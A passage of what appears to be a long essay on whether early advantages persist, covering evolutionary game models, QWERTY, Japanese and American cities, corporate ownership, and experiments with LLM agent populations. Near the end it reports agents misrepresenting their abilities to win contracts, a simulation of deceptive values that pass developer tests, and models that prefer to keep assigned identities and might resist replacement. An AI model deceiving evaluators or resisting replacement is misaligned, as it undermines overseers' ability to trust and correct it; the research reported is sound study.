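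The other objection, by Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong, is that a strategy nobody would sensibly use can reverse the result. Their point can be illustrated with a saboteur that lowers the payoff of every A agent it meets by 50, does nothing to B agents, and loses 60 itself in every meeting. If one A agent turns saboteur by accident, B becomes the better reply for the rest. If six of them move to B before the saboteur stops, B takes over, so one mistake has had the same effect as six. This seems a real concern for software, where a single malfunctioning agent can do a lot of damage.

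### Neighbours, noise and shared updates

The very long waits come from assuming that everyone interacts with everyone. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) found that history largely determines play in large populations of this kind, but that this can change when agents interact with only a few neighbours.

Suppose the thousand agents sit on a ring and each trades only with its two neighbours. An agent with one A neighbour and one B neighbour earns 3 by using A and 2 by using B, so it uses A. Two adjacent A agents therefore keep each other on A, and the agents on either side of them switch to A, followed by the agents beyond those. At a 1% switch rate, such a pair appears by chance somewhere on the ring about once every ten periods. If each cluster grows by one agent at each end per period, A covers half the ring after about 80 periods, and it would take the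 same time on a ring of a million agents. A return to B is practically impossible because it would take at least 500 simultaneous switches.

The same process would spread payment in advance through a ring of agents that trade on credit. With local trade, a population reaches its long-run norm sooner, whether that norm is good or bad.

Real networks lie in between. Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi found that tight local clusters speed up the change and long-distance links slow it down (as reported in Kreindler and Young, 2011, *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*). The opposite is true of diseases, because one contact is enough to infect someone, whereas an agent adopts a norm only after several of its partners have. AI agents that can trade with any other agent on the internet would be closer to the slow case.

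Kreindler and Young's own result is that even a fully mixed population can change quickly if agents are noisy enough. They assume that agents make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If A's share is x, an agent that reconsiders picks A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(5x − 2))),

where 5x − 2 is A's advantage in earnings and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Choose β so that 4% of agents pick A by mistake when everyone uses B. A's share then creeps up to between 6% and 7% and stalls. With 8% instead, the first mistakes make A less costly to try, so more agents try it. If everyone reconsiders once per period, the share goes from 8% to 12%, 16% and 18%, and passes 90% in the thirteenth period, however large the population is.

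For these two norms the critical rate is about 6%. The wait grows exponentially with the number of agents below that rate and has a fixed upper limit above it. Kreindler and Young estimate waits of 20 to 50 periods at an initial error rate of about 5%, provided the new norm is sufficiently better than the old one. In *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues later derived an upper limit on the wait that doesn't depend on the network's shape.

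How long a population stays in one equilibrium depends heavily on the kind of noise. If 8% of agents switched at random, regardless of what they would lose, A's share would stay around 8%, well short of 40%. But Kreindler and Young point out that their "mistakes" could equally be differences in what agents gain from each norm. In that case, a market of varied AI agents might abandon a poor norm much sooner than one of near-identical agents.

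All these models also assume that agents switch independently. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) argues that stochastic stability can give unrealistic results when agents can act as a coalition. AI agents can switch together without forming a coalition, because one update to a dominant model can move a whole market across the threshold. The wait would then depend on when the developer issues that update, instead of being 10⁵¹² periods.

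### The same start under two learning rules

So far, the payoffs and the starting shares have determined which basin a population is in. *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* (Golman and Page, 2009) examines whether the way agents learn also matters. It compares the replicator equation, in which agents copy whatever has done well, with a rule under which agents who reconsider switch to the best reply to the current population.

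In symmetric games with two actions, such as the two-norm game, both rules give the same basins because they move the population towards whichever action currently earns more, differing only in speed. With three actions, the basins can differ completely. The table shows one of Golman and Page's games, with the payoff to the row's action against each opposing action.

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
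|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | −5 | −0.2 |
| Action 2 | −123 | 2 | 2 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a third of the population starts on each action, average earnings are −1.4 for action 1, about −40 for action 2 and 0 for action 3.

Under the best-reply rule, agents leave actions 1 and 2 at the same rate and move to action 3. Action 1 never recovers, because action 2 shrinks no faster than action 1 and keeps lowering its payoff. Once less than 1.6% of the population plays action 1, action 2 earns more than zero, and everyone moves to action 2.

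Under the replicator equation, action 2 does so badly that its share drops almost to zero at once. Without it, action 1 earns more than action 3 and takes over. The same population playing the same game ends up earning 2 per agent under one rule and 1 under the other. As Golman and Page make the payoffs more extreme, the share of starting points from which both rules lead to the same outcome shrinks towards zero.

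They admit that games like this may be unlikely in the real world, and offer a more natural one in which each player can work alone, cooperate, exploit naive cooperators, or be a naive cooperator. When the stakes are large enough, best reply leads to working alone from almost every start. Everyone quickly switches to exploiting the naive cooperators, and by the time those are gone, too few real cooperators remain for cooperation to be worthwhile. Copying leads to cooperation from almost every start, because the naive cooperators disappear while there are still enough real ones.

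Copying isn't always the better rule, since it led to the worse outcome in the three-action game. Starting conditions are hard to choose because some AI agents might calculate a best reply, while others might spread as customers and developers copy what has worked. A starting mix that is safe under one process could be in the wrong basin under the other.

### Repeated dealings allow almost anything

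Agents that meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other, which adds a huge number of equilibria. The prisoner's dilemma is again an example. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, the players expect to play ten rounds in all.

If both players cooperate until someone cheats and then cheat for ever, a cooperator totals 30 and a player who cheats at once totals 14, as with tit-for-tat, so neither has a reason to cheat. Constant cheating by both is also an equilibrium, since cooperating alone earns nothing. In another, lopsided equilibrium, one player cheats every second round, the other always cooperates, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent cheating. The exploiter averages about 4 a round and the victim about 1.5. Even in the round when cheating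 is most tempting, the victim expects 15.8 from continuing to cooperate and 14 from cheating.

The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that almost any feasible pattern of average payoffs can be an equilibrium if players are likely enough to meet again and each gets more than it could guarantee itself alone. Agents that can read each other's code may have a similar range of equilibria in a single meeting. The theorem gives no reason to expect one of these equilibria over another, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on the starting conditions.

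But "equilibrium" here means only that no single player gains by deviating. This is a weaker condition than stability, so a cooperative equilibrium may not last. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated populations in which pairs interacted 100 times, and each agent decided how much to give based on what its partner had last given. Some populations began with only perfect reciprocators and others with only selfish agents. With simple strategies, cooperation evolved and lasted under a wide range of conditions. When the researchers allowed slightly more flexible strategies, cooperation ended up very low from both starting points.

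The cause was drift. Once everyone gives generously, it hardly matters exactly how an agent would respond to a stingy partner, so those responses change at random. In some of the resulting populations, agents that give more than a stingy partner but less than a generous one can spread. Agents that always give a little less than they receive then replace them. Starting in the cooperative equilibrium made no lasting difference, even though that equilibrium existed throughout.

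### Competition between groups at different equilibria

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, argued in 1990 that if many groups settle on different norms, competition between groups can select among those norms. Migration ordinarily hinders selection among groups because it soon makes them alike. But groups at different equilibria can stay different, because a few migrants with a foreign norm do badly and give it up. The spread of the better norm from group to group then resembles the third phase of Wright's theory.

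Boyd and Richerson showed in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* that a better equilibrium can spread by imitation between groups, without groups destroying each other. Suppose AI agents in one network all use B and earn 2 each, and they can observe a neighbouring network where all agents use A and earn 3 each. Each agent compares its earnings with another agent's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to copy that agent. If more than about 13% of these comparisons are with the neighbouring network, enough agents keep copying A for it to take over the first network, even though none of them used it at first.

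The first agents to copy A lose money because almost none of their partners use it yet. The process works only if agents judge the norm by how much it earns for agents elsewhere, and if new copiers keep replacing those who give up. A designer of AI agents could easily prevent this by having them test a norm with their own partners before adopting it.

In models that Weidenholzer surveys, agents can also choose where to trade, and they leave places with the safe but poorer norm for places where the better one prevails. If some agents cannot move, both norms can persist.

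Evidence from human societies is suggestive at best. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) interviewed 759 people from four pastoral ethnic groups in Kenya and found that people were more willing to cooperate with culturally similar groups. They take this as a sign that competition between groups shaped the norms. The result is consistent with that explanation, but people might trust those who resemble them for other reasons. In *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, Smith (2020) accepts that cultural groups compete but doubts that blind conformity holds them at different equilibria, since people seem to evaluate and redesign their norms to suit their own interests. AI agents, or their owners, could presumably do the same.

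In Efferson and colleagues' simulations, group competition sustained cooperation only when combined with repeated interactions. On its own it failed, partly because the groups quickly became alike. The combination often produced agents that cooperated within their group but not with outsiders. The researchers' participants in Papua New Guinea behaved the same way. If AI systems did too, people might well be among the outsiders.

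### Size, rate and time

Whether a population is still in its starting equilibrium depends on how many agents have to switch together, how often they switch, and how long they have been competing, though time matters least. If the ten B agents reconsider hourly, the chance that they have left B is about 10% after ten years and 65% after a hundred.

The other two quantities have far larger effects. Raising the switch rate from 1% to 10% cuts the average wait from 830,000 periods to about 120. Slow correction of mistakes has a similar effect, because if an agent takes ten periods to reconsider a stray switch, about a tenth of the agents are off the norm at any time. Raising the payoff for a match on A from 3 to 8 lowers the threshold to 0.2, so two switches are enough, and the wait at the original 1% rate falls to about 290 periods.

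In a fully mixed market of a thousand independent agents, the same tenfold rise in the switch rate shortens the wait from 10⁵¹² periods to about 10¹³⁷, which makes no practical difference.

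## Whether early advantages lasted among technologies, cities and firms

Unlike the agents in those models, people plan ahead, copy each other deliberately and sometimes agree to change course together. Technologies, cities and firms have long competed under these conditions, so their history is closer than gene experiments to what AI systems may face. Economists have used this history to study whether an early lead lasts after the reason for it is gone.

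### Nine customers can settle a market

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an old one. Customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and cannot switch after choosing. Half of them prefer A at first and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for example because engineers learn from its faults. Economists call this increasing returns.

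Suppose that customers who prefer A get 10 from it and 7.5 from B, that the others get the reverse, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. Once B is three adopters ahead, even customers who prefer A do better with B, so everyone who arrives later picks B and its lead keeps growing. The same happens for A if it gets three ahead first. Until then, each new customer is equally likely to choose A or B, and on average one side gets three ahead after only nine customers.

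The first customer's choice raises a technology's chance of winning from 50% to 67%, and a second customer who makes the same choice raises it to 83%. Stronger initial preferences make each customer's choice matter less. If a lead of 30 were needed to change people's minds, it would take 900 customers on average to decide the winner, and the first would raise the chance only to about 52%.

Both technologies start level in this model, so chance determines the winner. But a developer who signed up two customers before the market opened would raise its technology's probability of winning to 83%, just as if it had gained that lead by luck. Snarkmarket's *The murmur of the snarkmatrix…* quotes a passage in which Arthur compared the process to the founder effect in genetics.

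The better technology does not always win. Suppose everyone gets 10 from A and 8 from B at first, but each adopter adds 1 to A's value and 2 to B's. Every customer picks A. The eleventh gets 20 from it, but would have got 28 from B if the first ten had chosen B. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that rational expectations about other people's choices can make this worse. Expectations can also override an early lead, as the economist Paul Krugman has argued.

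All this depends on increasing returns. If a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, as hydroelectric power does when good dam sites run out, new customers choose whichever technology is behind, and the two end up with equal shares regardless of the order in which customers arrive. Two technologies can also share a market if the gains from further adoption run out.

Arthur's historical examples vary in strength. Petrol cars gained their lead over steam cars between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam engine could match a conventional car's weight and fuel cost, but an estimate for a car nobody had developed is weak evidence that the wrong technology won. Clocks are a stronger example. Some early ones, including one in Florence cathedral, ran anticlockwise, and that convention disappeared after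 about 1550. Neither direction is better, so quality can't easily explain why it disappeared.

### The dispute over the keyboard

The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard, discussed in David (1985), *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes arranged the keys of his typewriter in 1873 so that the type bars would jam less often. Later machines did not need this layout, but employers had bought QWERTY machines and typists had learned to use them. According to AcaWiki's *Clio and the economics of QWERTY*, David argued that the spread of touch typing then locked the layout in, although better ones such as Dvorak's became available.

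Lin and Rauch (2020), in *What Future for History Dependence in Spatial Economics?*, list David's conditions for an early advantage to last: technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and investments that are hard to reverse. With typewriter keyboards, a typist's skill is useful only on a machine with the layout they learned, a common layout is cheaper to teach and supply, and retraining takes time.

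*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Dvorak's supporters rely on a 1944 US Navy study that reported speed gains of up to 75% after retraining. A 1956 government study found QWERTY at least as efficient, and later research found little or no advantage for Dvorak, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*.

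The Navy also measured its two groups differently, as a post on Yarchive explains. It compared the Dvorak group's speed on the first and last days of training, but the QWERTY group's average speed over the first four days and the last four. If a typist improved steadily from 40 to 60 words a minute over 21 days, the method used for the Dvorak group would show a gain of 20 words a minute, and the method used for the QWERTY group would show a gain of 17.

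Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory markets in 2009 and found none that stayed with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). This is some evidence against lock-in, but a small group, like the ten agents, can leave a poor norm far more easily than a large one. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) tested stories about the keyboard's origins with probability theory and computer searches, and strongly supported David's position.

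Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the better case in their dispute with David over whether QWERTY is worse than rival layouts. But that dispute is about waste, and an early advantage can last without causing any. If two layouts are equally good, the one that spreads first may still keep the other out permanently. Economists have little reason to mind this, but people who care about the values of AI systems might mind a great deal, because two norms can be equally profitable and very different morally.

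The keyboard is a single case that economists chose because it was striking, so it can't show how often early advantages last. Cities provide better evidence because researchers can compare hundreds of them.

### Japanese cities after the bombing

In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) studied 303 Japanese cities, 66 of which the Allies had heavily bombed in the Second World War. The bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in those 66 cities and killed about 300,000 people. If city sizes depended on accidents of history, the bombing might have changed them permanently.

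Davis and Weinstein compared each city's growth between 1940 and 1947 with its growth afterwards, using deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the change caused by bombing. A coefficient of 0 would mean that cities never recovered their losses, and −1 would mean full recovery. The estimate for 1960 was −1.048. When they controlled for prewar growth, the estimate was −0.76 for 1960 and −1.027 for 1965, so recovery took slightly longer than the first estimate suggested but was still complete within twenty years.

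Government money explains little of this. The four hardest-hit cities grew by 55% to 96% between 1947 and 1960, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. Returning refugees are a more serious explanation, because deaths averaged only about 1% of the population in cities that had any deaths. But the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21% of Hiroshima's residents and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, and both cities still returned to their earlier growth trends.

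Davis and Weinstein think that lasting natural advantages, such as rivers, coasts and plains, decide where people concentrate. The Japanese regions that were most crowded in 1600 were mostly still the most crowded in 1998, with a correlation of 0.76. Even the density of Stone Age archaeological sites has a correlation of 0.53 with modern population density. In their view, the benefits of being near other people and firms affect how much people concentrate in those places. The five largest regions had 25% of the population in 1920 and 41% in 1998, after Japan had industrialised.

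### What a recovery can't show

A complete recovery from a shock could mean that the competition has only one stable outcome, or that it has several and the shock was too small to push the population out of its basin of attraction.

Suppose all agents use norm A for failed deliveries, and a faulty update converts half of them to B. A is still above the 40% share it needs to recover, so everyone returns to A. If the update had converted 65% of the agents, B would have taken over, so the recovery doesn't show that A always wins. It shows only that A's basin extends at least as far as the shock pushed the population. Davis and Weinstein recognise this problem and say that theories with increasing returns make no clear prediction about recovery.

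A failure to recover is more informative, provided that enough time has passed and the shock did not permanently change what was advantageous. Germany's main air hub moved from Berlin to Frankfurt after the country was divided, and did not move back after reunification. Lin and Rauch take this as a sign that the hub could have settled in more than one place, and that the cost of building a new one kept it in Frankfurt.

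The speed of recovery may also reveal a nearby threshold. Under the replicator equation, A's share rises half as fast from 45% as from 50%, because 45% is so close to the threshold. If A earned 1 more than B whatever their shares, the two speeds would be almost the same. Researchers could therefore check whether recovery slows sharply as the damage increases. Hiroshima took a little longer to recover than other cities, but one city is not enough to tell whether the cause was a nearby threshold or the amount of rebuilding.

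Another kind of test uses cities that lost their original advantage rather than their people. If natural advantages alone determine a city's size, a city that loses its advantage should shrink towards the size of its neighbours. If several outcomes are possible, it may stay large.

### Towns at the rapids

*Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) applies this test to American towns that grew up where rapids forced boats to stop and people carried the cargo overland, which is called portage. For example, tobacco growers upstream of the falls on the James River sent their crop down in small boats to meet ocean-going ships at the falls, and the trading place became Richmond, Virginia. Canals and railways later made the stop unnecessary. On the average river in the study, the share of the river's water-transport jobs in counties at the rapids fell from 13.1% in 1880 to 2.6% in 1930.

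The rapids lie along the "fall line", where rivers drop from higher ground to the coastal plain of the south-eastern United States. Bleakley and Lin counted every place where a major river crosses this line, whether or not records show an early trading post there. Counting every crossing avoids the weakness of the lists of evolutionary convergences, which omit the failures. They compared these places with others in the same river basins.

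In 2000, counties within 15 miles of a portage site were about 2.5 times as densely populated as otherwise similar counties. Their density relative to other counties was about 58% higher in 1950–2000 than in 1790–1870, when portage was still useful.

The exceptions also fit the explanation. The Mississippi carries so much water across the fall line that no rapids form, and no city stands there. Louisville, Georgia, which was briefly the state capital, lies at the falls of a river with little land upstream to supply trade. It is now about a tenth the size of Augusta, on the next river.

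Bleakley and Lin found little sign that towns at portage sites stayed large because their old buildings and railways were still useful. If that were the reason, the early advantage would be fading slowly, and there might be only one stable outcome. But only a small fraction of today's housing dates from the portage era, and that fraction is smaller at portage sites than elsewhere. They cannot rule out some other durable asset, but they think people mainly want to be where other people are, and the rapids originally determined which of many similar places that was.

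### Why Japan and America differ

Both results make sense if we compare the benefit of being near others with the difference between places. Suppose each firm earns 3 times the fraction of all firms that are in its town, and a firm in town X earns an extra 1 because X has a better harbour. If every firm is in Y, each earns 3, and one that moves to X alone earns about 1, so firms stay in Y even though X is better. X attracts firms only if it already has more than a third of them. If the harbour were worth 4, the first firm to move would gain, and all firms would end up in X wherever they started.

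Bleakley and Lin suggest that terrain is one reason the findings differ. Japan is mountainous, so its few good sites may be much better than the rest. The American South and Midwest are fairly flat, and many sites along a river are about equally good. This explanation is plausible, although it is based on only two countries.

A large enough collapse can erase an early advantage even where similar sites compete. Lin and Rauch describe a study of Roman towns, which remained inhabited in France after the Western Empire fell but collapsed in England. By the time English towns revived, trade by river and sea had become more important, and the towns grew up near coasts and navigable rivers. French towns stayed at their inland Roman sites and grew less.

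### Company law and company ownership

Firms can copy each other far more easily than cities can move, so they might be expected to converge. Hansmann and Kraakman (2001), in *The End of History for Corporate Law*, argued that basic company law was already highly uniform across developed economies and would become more so. They saw a broad consensus that managers should serve shareholders, partly because other models had failed, including an American one that gave managers more freedom.

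Bebchuk and Roe (1999) argued in *A Theory of Path Dependence in Corporate Ownership and Governance* that a country's present company structures depend on its earlier ones. They point out that Western Europe, the United States and Japan grew more alike in living standards and business practices after 1945, but not in company ownership. In some countries firms had many small shareholders and powerful managers, in others they had a few dominant owners, and in others workers had strong influence.

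One reason is that existing owners can block a change that would benefit shareholders as a whole. Suppose an owner with 51% of a firm worth 100 gets another 10 from controlling it, for a total of 61. Giving up control would raise the firm's value to 115, but the owner's share would be worth only 58.65. The owner would therefore refuse, even though shareholders together would gain 5. Initial owners can also influence the law, which then shapes later ownership. Bebchuk and Roe call these two mechanisms structure-driven and rule-driven path dependence.

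The two sides partly describe different things, since countries can share a legal form for companies and still differ in who owns them. The claim about law has also held up less well than its title suggests. Welsh, Spender and colleagues (2014), in *The end of the ‘End of History for Corporate Law’?*, point to the continued importance of models in which companies serve workers and others as well as shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman themselves called the title hyperbolic in *Reflections on the End of History for Corporate Law* (2012), though they still saw broad convergence. If a consensus among lawyers and politicians produced the uniformity, that uniformity is poor evidence that competition would have led to the same result from any starting point.

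### When early advantages last

Across these cases, early advantages lasted when the benefit of matching or joining others was larger than the difference in quality between options, and when no shock was big enough to cross the threshold. They also lasted when those who had gained from them could block a change. Lin and Rauch find that even severe temporary shocks rarely change the relative sizes of cities permanently, while there is more evidence of lasting effects on where industries locate and on the character of neighbourhoods. It is still unclear why persistence should depend on scale.

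A position often outlasted the activity that created it. Richmond is still a city, although people there no longer earn a living by unloading tobacco from canoes. The first successful AI systems could similarly keep their customers for decades while losing the values they started with. A value would be protected as cities are only if other agents gained by matching it, as they do with a norm for handling failed deliveries.

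Early technical standards may not last as long among AI systems as they did among typists, because AI systems may find it easier to switch. A typist needs weeks to learn a new keyboard, but a program can often support two formats at once or translate between them, so it gains much less from using the same format as others. Translation doesn't resolve differences in norms about whom to trust or what counts as cheating, because two agents can understand each other and still disagree about, for example, a refund.

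## What experiments with populations of AI systems show

Historians can observe only one history of each city or keyboard layout, but researchers can restart a competition among AI agents from any starting point. Several teams have run such competitions with small populations, but few varied the starting point, so most of their results are only indirect evidence of how much it matters.

### One starting prompt, two markets

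In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, 20 agents answer arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers without being told the rules of their market. They all run on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and receives 100 for each answer. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500. In the other, wrong answers carry no penalty, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) costs 1. When agents go bankrupt, new ones replace them, using rewritten copies of the most profitable agents' prompts.

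At these prices, an agent in the first market breaks even if it is right 80% of the time, and one in the second breaks even if it uses 100 tokens per problem. Both populations began far from those figures, with 37% accuracy and about 310 tokens. After 25 rounds, accuracy in the first market had reached 94%. In the second, where one late prompt included the line "Silence is mandatory", token use had fallen to 160 and accuracy to 10%, because agents that write out less of their working make more mistakes.

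The rules of the market clearly made a large difference, but all 30 runs began with rewritten copies of one short prompt, so the effect of different starts remains untested. In 8 of the 10 token-market runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder, compared with none of the 10 control runs, in which the researchers removed two agents at random each round. Because the prompts changed from one generation to the next, a founder's descendants could take over without keeping its traits, so this is not necessarily a founder effect.

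The runs were also short. The token market replaced about two agents per round, or 50 in all, enough to turn over a population of 20 two and a half times. The accuracy market had less than one full turnover. At the end, the average agent in the token market was still losing 60 units a round, so that population may not have settled.

An earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, used a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units, a donor gave some of its units away, and the recipient got twice that amount. The best-scoring half of the agents survived to the next generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those running on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those running on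 Gemini 1.5.

These models are now old, but the design is still useful for asking whether the starting point matters. The same rules led to different results with different models, but each model wrote the strategies in every generation, so these results don't isolate the effect of the start. A better test would keep the model the same and vary the first generation's strategies.

Vallinder and Hughes also noted that they couldn't rule out a bias in how models rewrite strategies, which might have changed cooperation without any selection. The market experiment addressed this with a control that removed agents at random. Accuracy in the control rose from 38% to 67%, although no agent gained anything by being right. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it is large enough to take seriously.

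Later work has moved towards agents that revise themselves. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

### Ninety-six starting programs

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) varied the starting point in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs, or "warriors", share a virtual computer's memory, each written to make the others crash. Each of the 96 runs began with a different human-written warrior. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then wrote and rewrote programs to find one that did well against the first warrior, then another that did well against both, and so on.

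To compare the runs, the researchers tested each round's champion against 317 human-written warriors and used its scores as a profile of its behaviour. Later champions beat or tied with more of these opponents, and the profiles from different runs became more alike, but a numerical summary of the programs' code varied about as much between runs in late rounds as in early ones. This resembles the bacterial experiments, in which fitness converged more than the underlying genes.

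The convergence is weak. It shows up only when the researchers pool many runs, and on the trend they fitted, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Some of it may come from how they measured behaviour. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of the champions' scores against an opponent is 0.25 when half of them beat it and 0.09 when 90% do. Champions therefore look more alike as they get better, even if they win in completely different ways.

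However, part of the design made convergence harder. In the full version of the experiment, the first warrior remained among the opponents throughout the run, so populations with different starting points also faced different opponents, yet they still became more alike. This is some evidence that different starting points lead to a single broad outcome in Core War, but it concerns fighting ability, and warriors have no trait comparable to honesty.

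The same experiment shows that a competition may not settle at all. When each new champion had to beat only the previous one, many sets of three champions formed a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Training against champions from up to ten previous rounds reduced the number of cycles by 77%.

### Harmful values that pass the test

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, varied the starting values themselves in a numerical simulation without language models. Each simulated AI model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how good it looks on a developer's test and another for how much good it does in the world. Models that score well on the test leave more copies.

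The beliefs come from three groups. Benign beliefs average 0.7 both on the test and in their real effect, neutral ones are close to zero on both, and deceptive ones average 0.7 on the test but −0.7 in their real effect. The test can't distinguish benign beliefs from deceptive ones, so the landscape between them is flat, as it is between values under the strategy-stealing assumption.

When the deceptive group supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, an average of 32% of the final beliefs were harmful but scored well. When it supplied 50%, the figure was 55%. The starting mix therefore had a lasting effect. (The rise from 10% to 32% is partly a matter of definition, because the final figure counts every harmful belief that scores well, including those from the neutral group.)

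Eicher concludes that initial conditions strongly determine the outcome when there is no mutation. This is almost inevitable because offspring in these runs were exact copies, so selection could only choose among the beliefs already present. With mutation and strong selection, average test scores rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but those runs varied the strength of selection, not the starting mix, so we can't tell from them whether the starting mix still matters as much when mutation keeps adding new beliefs.

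Introducing test questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' average real value when Eicher made no other changes. Combined with mutation and steadily improving evaluators, the same questions reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about nine percentage points.

### The same game with one stable outcome or two

The most direct evidence of several stable outcomes comes from a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024). Randomly paired language-model agents each picked a name, such as Q or M. Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last few meetings. Populations with no history soon agreed on one name, although the rules didn't reward agreement across the whole group.

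The researchers then varied the starting point by filling every agent's memory with successful meetings on either Q or M. They also added committed agents that always used the other name, and counted how many were needed to convert the rest.

| Model | Runs that settled on M and on Q from no history | Committed agents it took to overturn M | Committed agents it took to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
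| Llama 2 70B | 36 and 4 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 and 0 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 and 0 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 and 14 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

With three of the four models, a population that started on either name stayed on it unless committed agents intervened, so the game had two stable outcomes, and which one a population reached depended on where it started. With Llama 3.1, a population that started on Q switched to M immediately without outside pressure, so there was only one stable outcome.

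The payoffs were the same for all four models and treated the two names identically, so the formula for two-type games would put the threshold at 50% whichever name came first. Whether the starting point mattered therefore depended on how the agents responded to their experiences, and could not have been predicted from the game's rules alone.

Tests of single agents would not have revealed it either. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The difference appeared after failures. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent with the reverse history chose Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this accumulated until every run ended on M. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have had no real preference, since a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur by chance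 about 8% of the time.

The names game has no births, deaths or copying of successful agents, so it is evidence about conventions, not natural selection. The names are also arbitrary letters, and a model might respond very differently to a norm about cheating, because training has shaped its responses to that subject.

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) studied a game with two equilibria and higher stakes. Thirty investors in a fund each decide whether to withdraw their money early or wait. Withdrawing pays 1. Waiting pays more when the economy is strong, but less when many others withdraw, because the fund must sell assets at a loss to pay them. Economic strength, θ, runs from 0 to 1.

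When θ is 0.7 and the cost of selling assets is set to one of the paper's values, waiting pays 1.4 if everyone else waits but only 0.92 if everyone else withdraws. "All wait" and "all withdraw" are therefore both equilibria, as they are for any θ between 0.5 and about 0.76.

The researchers first used Q-learners, simple programs that keep an estimate of what each action earns and usually pick the better one. In 25 repetitions of 500,000 episodes each, the learners never split between the two equilibria. They settled on the action that pays best if every other investor is equally likely to withdraw or wait. Under that rule, an investor withdraws when θ is below about 0.56 and waits when it is above.

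The learners start by choosing almost entirely at random, so about half of them withdraw in each early episode and every population begins near the same even mix. The experiment therefore shows only where populations go from that mix, which may be why only one outcome appears in a game that should have two. A population that had already learned to withdraw at θ = 0.7 might well have continued to do so, but the experiment did not include one.

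The way agents made decisions also changed the outcome. Waiting paid either a certain 2θ or a gamble between 2 and nothing with the same average. The Q-learners treated the gamble as much worse, and withdrew even at some values of θ where waiting was better on average whatever the others did. Language models treated the two payoffs alike. They withdrew almost only when this was efficient if the fund could sell assets at low cost, but failed to agree in part of the middle range when sales were very costly. Golman and Page had found that two learning rules can lead from the same starting point to different equilibria, and predicting the outcome here would also require knowing how the agents learn or reason.

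### Identities that models prefer to keep

*The Artificial Self* (2026) argues that an AI system's idea of what it is probably also has many stable forms. An AI could identify with its trained parameters, a single conversation, a character or a whole family of models. One that identifies with its parameters might resist their replacement, while one that identifies with the model family might see replacement as a stage of growing up.

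In the paper's experiments, 13 models were given different identities in their system prompts and rated how they would feel about switching to each alternative. Models given any of six coherent identities preferred to keep it in 75% to 96% of trials. When the prompt said only that they were AI assistants, they preferred to switch 84% of the time. The models also gave very low ratings to an identity full of contradictions, which suggests that only coherent identities are stable.

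A later experiment with five models weakened that conclusion. In 36 of 48 set-ups, models that held a contradictory identity gave it the highest average rating. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for most of these cases because they favoured almost any identity they were given. More capable models noticed the contradictions more often, but still sometimes found reasons to keep the identity.

Both experiments varied the starting point, but each trial lasted only one conversation, and neither experiment let identities compete or pass to new agents. A model that rates its assigned identity highly may just be following its prompt. When given the bare prompt, 11 of the 13 models favoured the "character" identity. If that preference influenced which identities were passed on over many generations, several apparently stable identities could still give way to one.

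### Common training as a rival explanation

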